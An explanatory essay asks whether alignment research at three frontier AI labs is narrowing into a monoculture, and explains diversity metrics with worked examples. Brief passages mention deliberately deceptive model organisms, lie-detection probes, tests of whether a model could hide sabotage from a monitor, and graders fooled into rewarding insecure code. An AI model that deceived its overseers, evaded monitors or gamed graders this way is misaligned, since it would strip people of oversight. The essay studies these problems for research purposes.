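# Is alignment research at frontier AI labs becoming a monoculture? What can be measured and what it shows

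## The labs, their safety teams and the claim of narrowing

Alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence systems follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight, as the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the goal in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Much of this work happens at the companies that build the most capable models. Critics say that these companies' safety teams now share a few methods and a common set of assumptions, and that the range was wider in the late 2010s. Such a state is called a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. If the critics are right, the teams could all miss the same problem.

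"Safety research" includes alignment research as well as work against misuse, such as stopping a criminal from getting help with a weapon. Many of the available figures cover all safety research.

### The three labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Training such a model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so there are few frontier labs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had carried out the largest publicly known training runs and ranked among the most cited companies in AI research. Most studies of the question cover the same three.

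Google DeepMind began as DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other AI group, in 2023. According to a February 2025 hiring notice from Google DeepMind, its first team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) dates to 2016. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. An earlier DeepMind recruitment post describes an Alignment Team that studied how a system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes, and a Scalable Alignment Team that worked on getting AI to do what people want even when people find it hard to determine what they want. Today's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, under Rohin Shah, grew out of both.

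OpenAI started in late 2015 and soon had a safety team under Dario Amodei, who went on to lead the company's work on large language models. OpenAI announced his departure on 29 December 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Amodei and other former employees then founded Anthropic because, according to The Decoder, they worried about OpenAI's focus on products and thought its safety measures were insufficient. Anthropic therefore had safety researchers from its first day. Ngo (2026), a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, points out in the critical history *What just happened?* that Anthropic's first paper already presented a chatbot as a "laboratory for alignment".

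Safety headcounts are rough. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 that about 200 people work on safety there, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). That figure includes people who build guardrails, write the rules for model behaviour and investigate abuse, so the number doing alignment research must be a good deal smaller. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, which makes the safety share a little over 4%. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) had put the share below 3% at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and below 5% at Anthropic. The two figures for OpenAI come from different dates and probably use different definitions of safety staff.

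For the other two labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best available number is indirect. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of a March 2026 Bloomberg column (Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*), puts the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000. Subtracting OpenAI's 200 and the two or three at xAI leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Anthropic probably has more of them, since Google DeepMind guessed in a 2025 notice that Anthropic's safety team was substantially bigger than its own. These groups are small enough that a few dozen people changing direction could change the overall mix of research.

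### What the teams work on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, shapes how most chatbots respond. A human rater compares two of the model's answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what raters prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Some variants use an AI as the rater. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written set of principles. RLHF began as a safety technique, but as Delaney and colleagues point out, it also makes chatbots more helpful, and so more valuable as products. Much of this work happens outside the safety teams. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people across the industry do this kind of work, mostly in the "post-training" teams that turn a raw model into a finished one.

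RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise an AI when raters can't do this. In one technique, called debate, two copies of a model argue and a person decides who won. Similarly, a homeowner who may be unable to judge an engineer's report on a cracked wall could learn a lot by listening to two engineers argue over it. However, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard pieces and leave the opponent unable to say which piece contains the flaw. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a variant from Google DeepMind in which the opponent gives a probability for each piece, and the dishonest side must then say which probability is wrong. Delaney and colleagues put debate and RLHF in one category, "enhancing human feedback", while Arb Research keeps them apart, so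 a lab that does both will look narrower in the first scheme.

Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations, rather than only recording when the behaviour occurs. Some researchers want a full account of the steps between a question and its answer, which is the goal of Anthropic's "circuit tracing". Others accept a partial account if it is useful now. Google DeepMind's group, for example, helped to put probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, into the company's Gemini models to catch misuse.

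Robustness research deals with worst cases. A company's chatbot may refuse to give out a customer's address, then reveal it when somebody asks for it as part of a bedtime story. Researchers look for these tricks, called "jailbreaks", and build defences against them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test what harm a model could do, either on its own initiative or at the request of a malicious user. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a mock computer network. Google DeepMind also tests for stealth and for situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, because a model that lacks both would struggle to hide sabotage from a monitor. Labs use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

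Model organisms in alignment research are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive, or to have some other flaw, so that they can test whether their methods find or remove it. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for creatures that are harder to study. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's 2025 papers includes one that tested lie-detection techniques on a collection of dishonest models.

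Some theorists study what must be true of any agent, meaning any system that pursues goals, however it was built. Shah and Farquhar report a proof that a generally competent agent must learn a model of its world, and that an observer can identify this model from the agent's behaviour. Similarly, a taxi driver who can find a good route to every address in a city must have something like a map in her head. An older branch of this theory, agent foundations, is the mathematical study of ideal reasoners and has long been associated with a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The critics think theory is a large part of what the labs have left behind.

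### The claim and its doubters

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In June 2026 Irving and several colleagues announced a nonprofit, Resolution, originally named Sequent, and gave the state of the labs as one reason for staying outside them. They wrote that most safety research there "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They argue that lab methods mainly react to faults that have already appeared. These methods work, but without a principled account of when they will stop working, a model's good behaviour in testing gives weak grounds for trusting a far more capable successor. A researcher who joins a lab on the promise of trying something different might still find it hard to escape urgent near-term work.

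In Ngo's history of what he calls "pragmatic alignment", alignment researchers at all three companies first scaled up language models and then added RLHF. He thinks many of the safety arguments they gave for doing so were rationalisations, motivated by money, prestige and closeness to power.

The combined claim, in its strongest form, is that the labs once pursued competing approaches to alignment, dropped most of them, and all kept the same ones because those suit a company with a product to sell. Irving and Ngo have both worked inside the labs, but they also have a stake in the answer. Resolution hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million for work it says the labs neglect, and Ngo is arguing for a different kind of research.

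The claim combines narrowing and convergence, and either can occur without the other. A lab or the whole field narrows when it works on fewer topics over time, and labs converge when their research becomes more alike. Two labs could narrow without converging if each dropped half its topics but kept a different half. Or all three labs could take up the same new subjects, such as evaluations and model organisms, and each would become broader while the group became more uniform.

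The commercial part of the claim needs evidence about why people made their choices, which a count of topics can't supply. Some of that evidence has come out in court. Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded her AGI readiness team. She testified in 2026 that OpenAI had been very research-focused when she arrived and became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported, and she was describing the company's culture rather than its choice of alignment methods. Technical similarity could also explain many of the same facts, since all three labs build large language models and similar systems fail in similar ways.

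People at the labs dispute different parts of the claim. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) dispute that the labs' safety teams are alike. They say that their team at Google DeepMind has a "fairly different orientation" from its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI, as they perceive them. They say it builds technical tools for governance, prefers settling factual disagreements to advocacy, gives more attention to future systems much more capable than today's, and tries to fit its projects into one overall plan. A recruitment post is a natural place to stress what makes a team special, and they concede in a footnote that the technical work for governance is not most of the team's work. Still, the differences are specific enough to check against the team's output.

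Boaz Barak of OpenAI disputes that the labs are short of approaches. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, he writes that he doesn't believe all alignment lacks is "one clever idea". He thinks it needs ways to turn more computing power into better-behaved models, over many rounds of experiment. Shah made a similar point about Google DeepMind to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, saying that his team has plenty of ideas and that the hard part is getting them into Gemini without interfering with the hundred or so other requirements the model has to meet. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models.

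On this view, the labs may share a method simply because it works. But senior people at all three labs defend the same gradual, experimental approach, which is some evidence of convergence even if they are right about its merits. OpenAI accepts that variety matters. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says the field must "scale diversity" and commits $7.5 million to independent research, including conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the frontier labs.

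### The kinds of evidence

Counting papers is the most direct test of narrowing and convergence. A researcher sorts the labs' publications into categories and compares the shares. This misses unpublished work, and there is a lot of it. Delaney and colleagues list reasons for holding results back, from commercial secrecy to the effort of writing a paper. Shah and Farquhar say that most of the effort in their scalable-oversight group goes into debate experiments they have not yet published, so a count would record almost nothing for one of the team's main lines of work. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work is in the long "system cards" that accompany new models, which a search for papers can miss. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a count from January 2026, opens with a warning that it accurately measures something whose connection to the real object of interest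 is doubtful.

Topic models are algorithms that find recurring themes in a body of text from the words that occur together. Researchers don't have to choose categories in advance, but the results depend on vocabulary, and labs don't always use the same terms for the same subject. Google DeepMind uses "amplified oversight" for what Anthropic calls "scalable oversight", and a topic model might separate them into two topics.

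The research agendas that labs publish show what a team assumes as well as what it studies. But they describe what companies with reputations to protect intend to do, and they are not available for every lab. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda for OpenAI in 2025. Records of co-authorship and job moves can show how ideas might travel between labs, though researchers who write a paper together can still disagree about nearly everything else.

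No known study applies one fixed set of categories to all three labs' alignment research from the late 2010s to 2026. Any answer about the whole period has to draw on partial studies with different dates, categories and definitions of safety.

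## What would count as a monoculture

A research field is a monoculture if most of its researchers share methods and assumptions that would make them miss the same things, such as a flaw in a model or a better approach that nobody tries. Sharing a method isn't enough to make a field a monoculture. Most alignment researchers write their code in the same programming language, for example, but this causes little worry because it is hard to think of a danger it would hide.

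Four other conditions are easy to mistake for a monoculture. Each farming valley below is an example of exactly one of the five.

| Term | Meaning in research | A valley where it occurs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few organisations do most of the work | Three families own most of the land and grow twenty crops between them |
| Dominance | One topic takes most of the papers | Wheat covers most of the fields, but hundreds of farmers grow it, in varieties with different weaknesses |
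| Narrowing | The diversity of a lab's or a field's research falls over time | Each farmer grows half as many crops as ten years ago, but neighbours have kept different ones |
| Convergence | Labs become more like one another | Each farmer has taken up the neighbours' crops, so every farm now grows a bit of everything |
| Monoculture | Most researchers would miss the same things | Hundreds of farms grow dozens of crops, as they always have, and water them all from one well |

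A farmer wouldn't call the last valley a monoculture, but it has the kind of shared weakness that makes a real monoculture dangerous, because one poisoned well would ruin every harvest.

In these terms, the critics' complaint about the spread of RLHF is about dominance, and their complaint about the loss of theory is about narrowing. Both make a monoculture more likely because they leave fewer people who might see things differently, but neither proves that one exists. Three identical labs could still avoid being a monoculture if each employed theorists and experimenters who distrusted one another's results.

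### Where the idea comes from

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, apply the word to AI research as a whole. Their account centres on a contest proposed in 1985 by Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, who wanted to know what his small budget for speech recognition was buying. The grant would go to whoever transcribed the most words correctly from recordings they had never heard. This is an example of benchmarking, in which everyone attempts the same task and contestants are ranked by a single score. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. A year later, with five more teams, the statistical approach won easily.

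For about 25 years, the field kept a variety of methods despite benchmarking, because several families of model scored about equally well and reviewers also valued other qualities, such as needing few examples. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with over 10% less error than any rival. Its design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but its makers trained it on graphics chips, which let them build it far larger. From 2013, papers on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) multiplied while output on other families stayed flat, so the other families' share of a fast-growing field shrank.

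In Koch and Peterson's account, researchers converged on one strategy, building ever-larger neural networks, and one standard of success, accuracy. The harm is that researchers stop exploring. If a paper's worth depends on beating the best score, the safest career move is to make a small improvement to the current best model. Methods that were easier to explain, or that needed less data, lost ground. Koch and Peterson also credit the monoculture with much of the field's speed, and they say that whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge can't be answered. Their publication counts show dominance and narrowing, but the case that the field became a monoculture depends more on their interviews and archives, which show why researchers with very different subjects came to accept one measure of progress.

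Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry about scientists in every field relying on AI tools, and describe two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, the questions and methods are uniform. For example, when social scientists moved their studies online, they began to ask people about their own behaviour more and observe it less, because a questionnaire is easy to put on a website. In a monoculture of knowers, the standpoint is uniform, because the researchers have similar backgrounds and training or because AI tools have replaced a variety of people.

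Both kinds of monoculture leave science more exposed to error and missed discoveries, and make the problem hard to notice. Messeri and Crockett call it an "illusion of exploratory breadth" when researchers mistake the hypotheses their tools can test for all the hypotheses there are. A large number of new findings makes this mistake easier because it looks like the result of a wide search.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams with a source of advice that recommends the same choices to everyone. The advice helped only when the problem split neatly into separate parts and the teams used the advice in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar approaches and did worse in the long run. The paper includes no measurement of an actual monoculture, so this result is a warning about what could happen.

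*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents a mathematical model of monoculture in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either firm's own judgement. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet when both use it, the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had ranked the candidates themselves.

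To see why, suppose first that the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a firm's own ranking, and that the other firm has already hired the algorithm's favourite. The remaining firm can take the algorithm's runner-up or make a fresh ranking. If the fresh ranking has the same favourite, that person is gone, and the firm's own runner-up is on average as good as the algorithm's. If the favourites differ, the firm gets its own first choice. A fresh ranking therefore pays whenever

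E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the first and second choices in the fresh ranking, and σ₁ is the value of the algorithm's first choice. In words, a firm's first choice must be better on average than its second, even when an equally good judge prefers someone else. The proof also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its rival chooses less accurately. When both conditions hold, there is some level of accuracy at which the algorithm is good enough to win over both firms but not good enough to make up for the lost second opinion.

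Here the procedure for judging is uniform. Even without a disaster to trigger the harm, decisions get slightly worse, perhaps without anyone noticing. The loss may be small. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and it disappears under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong.

Raghavan has since argued that critics overrate the dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that people who judge separately still make many of the same mistakes, because they share a culture and see the same information. They also show that one shared algorithm can pool many independent judgements. In their hiring simulations, with 1,000 candidates, the pooled version did slightly better than firms that judged separately, and clearly better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Both points matter for the definition, because different methods may have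 the same blind spot and a shared method may have very few. If every lab ran the same ten safety checks, each with a different weakness, the labs would be uniform, but a dangerous model would have to get past all ten.

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the objection that a monoculture explores too little. They imagine people choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where each person picks the machine with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky early run on the better machine can make everyone abandon it permanently. If separate groups keep separate records, at least one group will probably keep playing it. Given enough time, people who share one record are more likely to end up wrong about which machine is better.

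Research is more like the slot machine example than the hiring one. Two firms can't hire the same person, so firms that agree on the best candidate still have to hire different people, but three labs can all choose the same method, or all drop another after the same few disappointing papers.

### Topic, method and assumption

Suppose a team wants to build a lie detector for language models. The project's topic is deception. Its method is to tell a model to lie in some answers and be truthful in others, record the model's internal activity, and train a probe to tell the two apart. Its assumption is that lies told for the model's own ends produce the same kind of internal activity as lies told on instruction. If that is false, the detector could score perfectly on instructed lies and miss every lie the model tells for its own ends.

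Research can be uniform at any of these levels, and variety at one doesn't guarantee variety at the next. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on four topics: RLHF, safety testing, mechanistic interpretability and robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person judged the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, a researcher who looked only at topics would see four kinds of work and miss that none of the papers cited an outside check. Any error they share is harder to catch without one.

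Seemingly opposite methods can also leave the same gap. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that machine-learning researchers mostly either chase benchmark scores or prove theorems about idealised systems. Neither does much to test explanations of how real models behave. Another possible gap is research with human participants. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts from several disciplines agreed that such research offers meaningful evidence about AI safety and ethics, yet the field undervalues it.

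Assumptions matter most, because one false assumption can make every method that depends on it fail. They are also the hardest to see. A paper's title usually gives the topic and its main text explains the method, but people seldom write down what everyone they know already believes. Messeri and Crockett note that when scientists in the past came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their own point of view for a neutral one, and the uniformity became visible only after different kinds of people joined them. Borrowed tools can hide assumptions too. A researcher who uses another lab's collection of deceptive answers also adopts that lab's idea of what deception is, perhaps without thinking about it.

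Outsiders are useful for this reason, and alignment may have too few of them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Members of an insular group can still disagree about nearly everything, so insularity is not the same as monoculture. But they will meet fewer people who find their starting assumptions strange.

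### Hard cases

Anyone who claims that alignment research is a monoculture has to identify an error that all the labs would miss. Two labs might both study deception, for example, but expect different results. One expects that training will eventually produce models that deceive on purpose, and builds model organisms to prepare for them. The other expects most apparent deception to be an artefact of contrived tests, and tries to show that it vanishes in realistic settings. The labs would look alike in a count of topics, and they may even use the same models and tests. But they aren't a monoculture on this question, because if either is wrong, the other is well placed to find out. Both might still assume that deception in today's models resembles deception in much more capable ones, and neither would be likely to notice if that were wrong.

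A field might have five techniques that all depend on people being able to recognise a good answer. One team trains a chatbot by RLHF. Another trains it directly on the answers that raters preferred, without a second model to predict their choices. A third trains it to imitate example answers written by people. A fourth generates a hundred answers and keeps the one that raters would probably like best, and a fifth uses an AI grader, which it checks against human ratings. A survey would put these techniques in different sections, but all five could reward a long computer program with a security hole that raters are unlikely to notice.

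If the field consisted of these five teams, it would be a monoculture at the level of assumption. The real field is harder to classify, because debate and other kinds of scalable oversight are meant to address this weakness. A shared assumption is less dangerous when some people are trying to do without it than when nobody has noticed it. How much less dangerous depends on how many people are working on the alternative and how far they have got.

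The hardest case to classify is a field whose members agree because the evidence settled the question. Surgeons all wash their hands before operating, and if they were wrong about germs, they would all be wrong together. Their agreement isn't a dangerous monoculture, because infections fell when surgeons adopted handwashing and hospitals still count infections, so someone would notice if it stopped working. For any shared view, the useful questions are whether the evidence could have contradicted it and whether anyone is still checking it.

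Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) ask in *Should attention be all we need?* when it is good for a science to unite behind one approach. Physicists have reason to expect a single theory to cover many phenomena, since the same few kinds of particle make up all matter. Machine-learning researchers united behind the transformer, the design underlying most language models, mainly because it worked. Its success is evidence in its favour, but doesn't show how well a neglected design would have done with the same investment.

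Alignment researchers have good evidence for some of what they agree on. For example, anyone with a model and some raters can check that RLHF makes chatbots more helpful. But nobody can yet test whether today's methods will also work on far more capable models, so if the labs agree that they will, something other than direct evidence must explain the agreement.

### What to look for

Research topics would suggest a monoculture if all three labs left the same subjects unstudied and nobody outside studied them either. If the labs had different gaps, that would be evidence against one. The spread of papers across topics also matters, and formulas can reduce it to one number. But topic counts are the weakest evidence because they can mislead in either direction, as the two labs that study deception and the five techniques that rely on raters show.

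Evidence about method is better. The labs would look like a monoculture if they relied so heavily on the same few techniques, datasets and measures of success that a flaw in one would undermine results at all three. They would look less like one if researchers studied the same question with tools that fail for different reasons. Conflicting results would be especially good evidence against a monoculture, since researchers with the same blind spot tend to agree.

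To find out whether researchers share assumptions, one has to ask them what they believe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked each participant a standard list of questions, including what the first human-level AI would probably look like. If staff at all three labs gave the same answers for the same reasons, and few of their projects would be useful if those answers were wrong, that would be strong evidence of a monoculture. Disagreement would be evidence against one, but only if it also affected what people worked on. Interviews can't uncover an assumption that the interviewer shares. The best way to find such an assumption is to look at cases where a model did something most researchers thought it wouldn't, and check whether anyone at the labs had been working on that possibility.

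## How diversity is turned into a number

Suppose a lab published on six topics one year, with three-quarters of its papers on one of them. In a later year it published equally on four topics. The lab covered fewer topics but spread its work more evenly, so it narrowed by the first measure and broadened by the second. Whether labs appear to have narrowed or converged can therefore depend on the formula used to measure diversity.

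### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) found that fields as different as ecology, economics and energy policy use "diversity" to mean some mixture of the same three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Five species of bird and five of insect have more disparity than ten species of insect, as *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) points out. Similarly, a lab that studies ten kinds of jailbreak may have as much variety and balance as one that studies ten unrelated subjects, but much less disparity.

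Stirling argues that diversity requires all three, and that a measure can mislead if it leaves one out. For example, an electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources could reasonably count as less diverse than a supply split equally among three similar sources.

### From shares to scores

An invented example with two labs and four topics shows how the formulas work. Early on, lab A devotes 60% of its papers to agent theory, 20% to interpretability, 20% to robustness and none to RLHF. Lab B devotes none to agent theory, 20% to interpretability, 20% to robustness and 60% to RLHF. Some years later, both labs have the same mix: 30% agent theory, 20% interpretability, 20% robustness and 30% RLHF.

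The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

HH = Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. It is also the chance that two papers picked at random (with the first put back before the second draw) are on the same topic. For lab A in the early period, it is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.44. US regulators use the same index to judge whether a few firms have too much of a market. A high score means low diversity, so researchers often turn it upside down. The inverse, 1/HH, is an effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally common topics that would give the same score. Lab A's early papers are as diverse as 1/0.44 = 2.27 equal topics, and so are lab B's. Later, each lab has 1/0.26 = 3.85.

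Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about the topic of a paper picked at random:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where a topic with no papers adds nothing. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question that could equally well go either way. If a lab has eight equally common topics, a guesser can always find the topic of a paper with three questions, by halving the list each time, so the entropy is 3 bits. With sixteen topics it is 4 bits. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that this makes entropy a poor measure of diversity in its raw form, because anyone would call sixteen equal species twice as diverse as eight, yet the score has risen by only a third. His remedy is to take the exponential, 2^H when the logarithm is to base 2, which gives 8 and 16. Lab A's entropy rises from 1.37 to 1.97 bits, and its effective number of topics on this measure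 rises from 2.59 to 3.92.

The two effective numbers differ because squaring gives the largest topics extra weight. Both belong to a family called Hill numbers:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

When q is 0, the formula counts the topics that have any papers. When q is 2, it gives the inverse Herfindahl index, and as q approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of entropy. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) plots the result for a range of q. A community whose curve is always higher is more diverse on all of these measures, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on q. A lab with 70% of its papers on one topic and 5% on each of six others scores 7, 3.15 and 1.98 as q goes from 0 to 1 to 2. A lab with three equal topics scores 3 at every q, so it ranks below the first lab when q is 0 or 1 and above it when q is 2.

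Critics of the frontier labs make different complaints, and testing them calls for different values of q. Using q = 2 is sensible for testing whether RLHF has become dominant, but bad for testing whether agent theory has disappeared, because a topic with 1% of the papers hardly affects the score. At q = 0 the score is simply the number of topics, so it would fall if agent theory disappeared, but a single stray paper would also count as an active line of research.

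### Adding the distance between topics

None of these formulas includes disparity. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, write that people outside ecology are amazed to learn that, on the usual measures, six dramatically different species are no more diverse than six species of barnacle. Rao-Stirling diversity corrects this by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them:

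D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ,

where the sum covers every pair of different topics once and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. Suppose that agent theory is at distance 1 from the other three topics, which are all at distance 0.5 from one another. Lab A's early score is (1 × 0.6 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.6 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.26. Lab B's is only 0.14, because its main topic is closer to its others. The Herfindahl index could not tell the two labs apart.

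This score can also be converted into an effective number, which is the number of equally common and completely different topics that would give the same diversity. Doubling the score gives the average distance between two papers picked at random, and Leinster and Cobbold show that the effective number is 1/(1 − average distance). For lab B, that is 1/(1 − 0.28) = 1.39, little more than a single topic.

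Martin Weitzman's measure uses the distances between topics and ignores their shares. One way to calculate it is to draw a family tree of the topics, joining the closest first, and add up the distances at which the branches join. Lab A's early tree joins interpretability to robustness at 0.5 and then agent theory to both at 1, for a total of 1.5. The total would be the same if agent theory were one paper in a thousand. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) applies several of these measures to AI research as a whole and points out that an extremely concentrated field can get a high Weitzman score if it has a long tail of unusual minority topics. The measure is better suited to showing which approaches survive than what most researchers do.

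| Measure | Lab A, early | Lab B, early | Each lab, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics (q = 0) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Exponential of entropy (q = 1) | 2.59 | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Inverse Herfindahl (q = 2) | 2.27 | 2.27 | 3.85 |
| Rao-Stirling | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Weitzman | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Researchers disagree about how well Rao-Stirling diversity combines the three properties. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects that the formula's two factors, distance and shares, can't cover three concepts, so variety and balance remain mixed together. Stirling's general version raises the distances to a power α and the shares to a power β. Setting both to 0 gives the number of topic pairs, which depends only on variety, and other settings bring in balance or disparity. But the mathematics doesn't determine the right setting, and *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance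 and disparity* (2019) describes how to weight disparity as an unsolved problem.

The distances are also a matter of judgement. Someone who groups debate with RLHF, as Delaney and colleagues do, would put the two close together, while someone who thinks debate solves RLHF's main problem would put them far apart. Stirling accepts this and doesn't claim that the formula measures diversity objectively. He offers it as a way to find out how much a conclusion depends on such judgements.

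### Measuring likeness between labs

Diversity scores for individual labs can't show whether the labs are converging. In the early period, labs A and B each have 2.27 effective topics, although they specialise in different areas. Two labs that both published 60% of their work on agent theory and nothing on RLHF would also have 2.27 each.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two sets of shares are. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, write it as the entropy of the two mixed together, minus the average of their separate entropies:

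JSD = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where p and q are now the two labs' lists of shares. Mixing labs A and B in equal parts gives 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%, with an entropy of 1.97 bits. Each lab alone has 1.37 bits, so the divergence is 0.6 bits. The minimum is 0, for labs with identical shares, and the maximum is 1, for labs with no topic in common.

DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, explain the number using trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. An observer walks into a random trial and hears one word. The divergence between the language of trials that end in conviction and those that end in acquittal is how much that word reduces her uncertainty about the verdict, on average. For the two labs, the divergence is how much a paper's topic reduces a reader's uncertainty about which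 lab published it, on average. Early on, 60% of papers are on agent theory or RLHF, and the topic of each identifies the lab with certainty, which provides 1 bit of information. The other 40% provide none, because both labs publish equally on those topics, so the average is 0.6 bits.

Later, the labs publish the same mix of topics, so the divergence is 0. Each lab has broadened, from 2.27 to 3.85 effective topics, and the two have converged. The average of the two labs was 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% in both periods, so a study that pooled their papers would find no change.

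The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each lab with the mixture, so it stays finite even when one lab has a paper on a topic and the other has none. The older Kullback-Leibler divergence can become infinite in that case. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can also be split into a contribution from each topic, as *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) shows for words. In the example, agent theory and RLHF contribute 0.3 bits each, so a researcher can see where the labs differ as well as how much.

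Researchers sometimes weight the mixture by the size of each sample, which changes the maximum possible score. If one lab published nine times as many papers as the other, even labs with no topic in common could score at most 0.47 bits, because a guesser would already be fairly sure where an unlabelled paper came from. Equal weights are better for comparing labs, since otherwise two labs could seem to converge only because one started publishing much more.

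With three labs, a researcher can compare each pair or use a single number from Jost. Jost's number is the effective number of topics in the equally weighted pool of labs divided by the effective number in a typical lab, both calculated from entropy. It ranges from 1, if all the labs are identical, to the number of labs, if they share no topics. Labs A and B start at 3.92/2.59 = 1.52 and end at 1.

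Jost shows how raw scores can mislead in this kind of comparison, using counts of butterflies from the canopy and understorey of a South American rainforest. The average species was more than 30 times as common in the layer it preferred. Yet dividing the average of the two layers' raw scores (one minus the Herfindahl index) by the score for the whole forest gave 95%, suggesting near-perfect similarity. The same division with effective numbers gave 59%, close to the 50% expected from two communities with no species in common. Raw scores of this kind are all close to 1 when there are many species, so almost any two diverse communities look alike.

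### When there are too few papers

The number of topics a lab covers depends partly on how many papers it publishes. Suppose each paper counts towards only one topic, and a lab divides its effort evenly between seventeen topics, so that each new paper is equally likely to be on any of them. Its first nine papers will cover about seven topics on average, and ninety papers will cover nearly all seventeen. A researcher who compared a year with nine papers to a year with ninety would conclude that the lab had more than doubled its range, even though it still divided its effort in the same way.

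Small samples distort the Jensen-Shannon divergence in the opposite direction, making it too high. Gerlach and colleagues show that two samples from the same source still have a positive divergence on average, because chance gives each a different mix. For two labs that both divide their effort evenly between the seventeen topics, with nine papers each, the expected divergence is about 0.6 bits, as large as the gap between labs A and B when they really did specialise in different subjects. With ninety papers each, it falls to about 0.07. So if labs publish more every year and change nothing else, each will seem to broaden and all of them will seem to converge.

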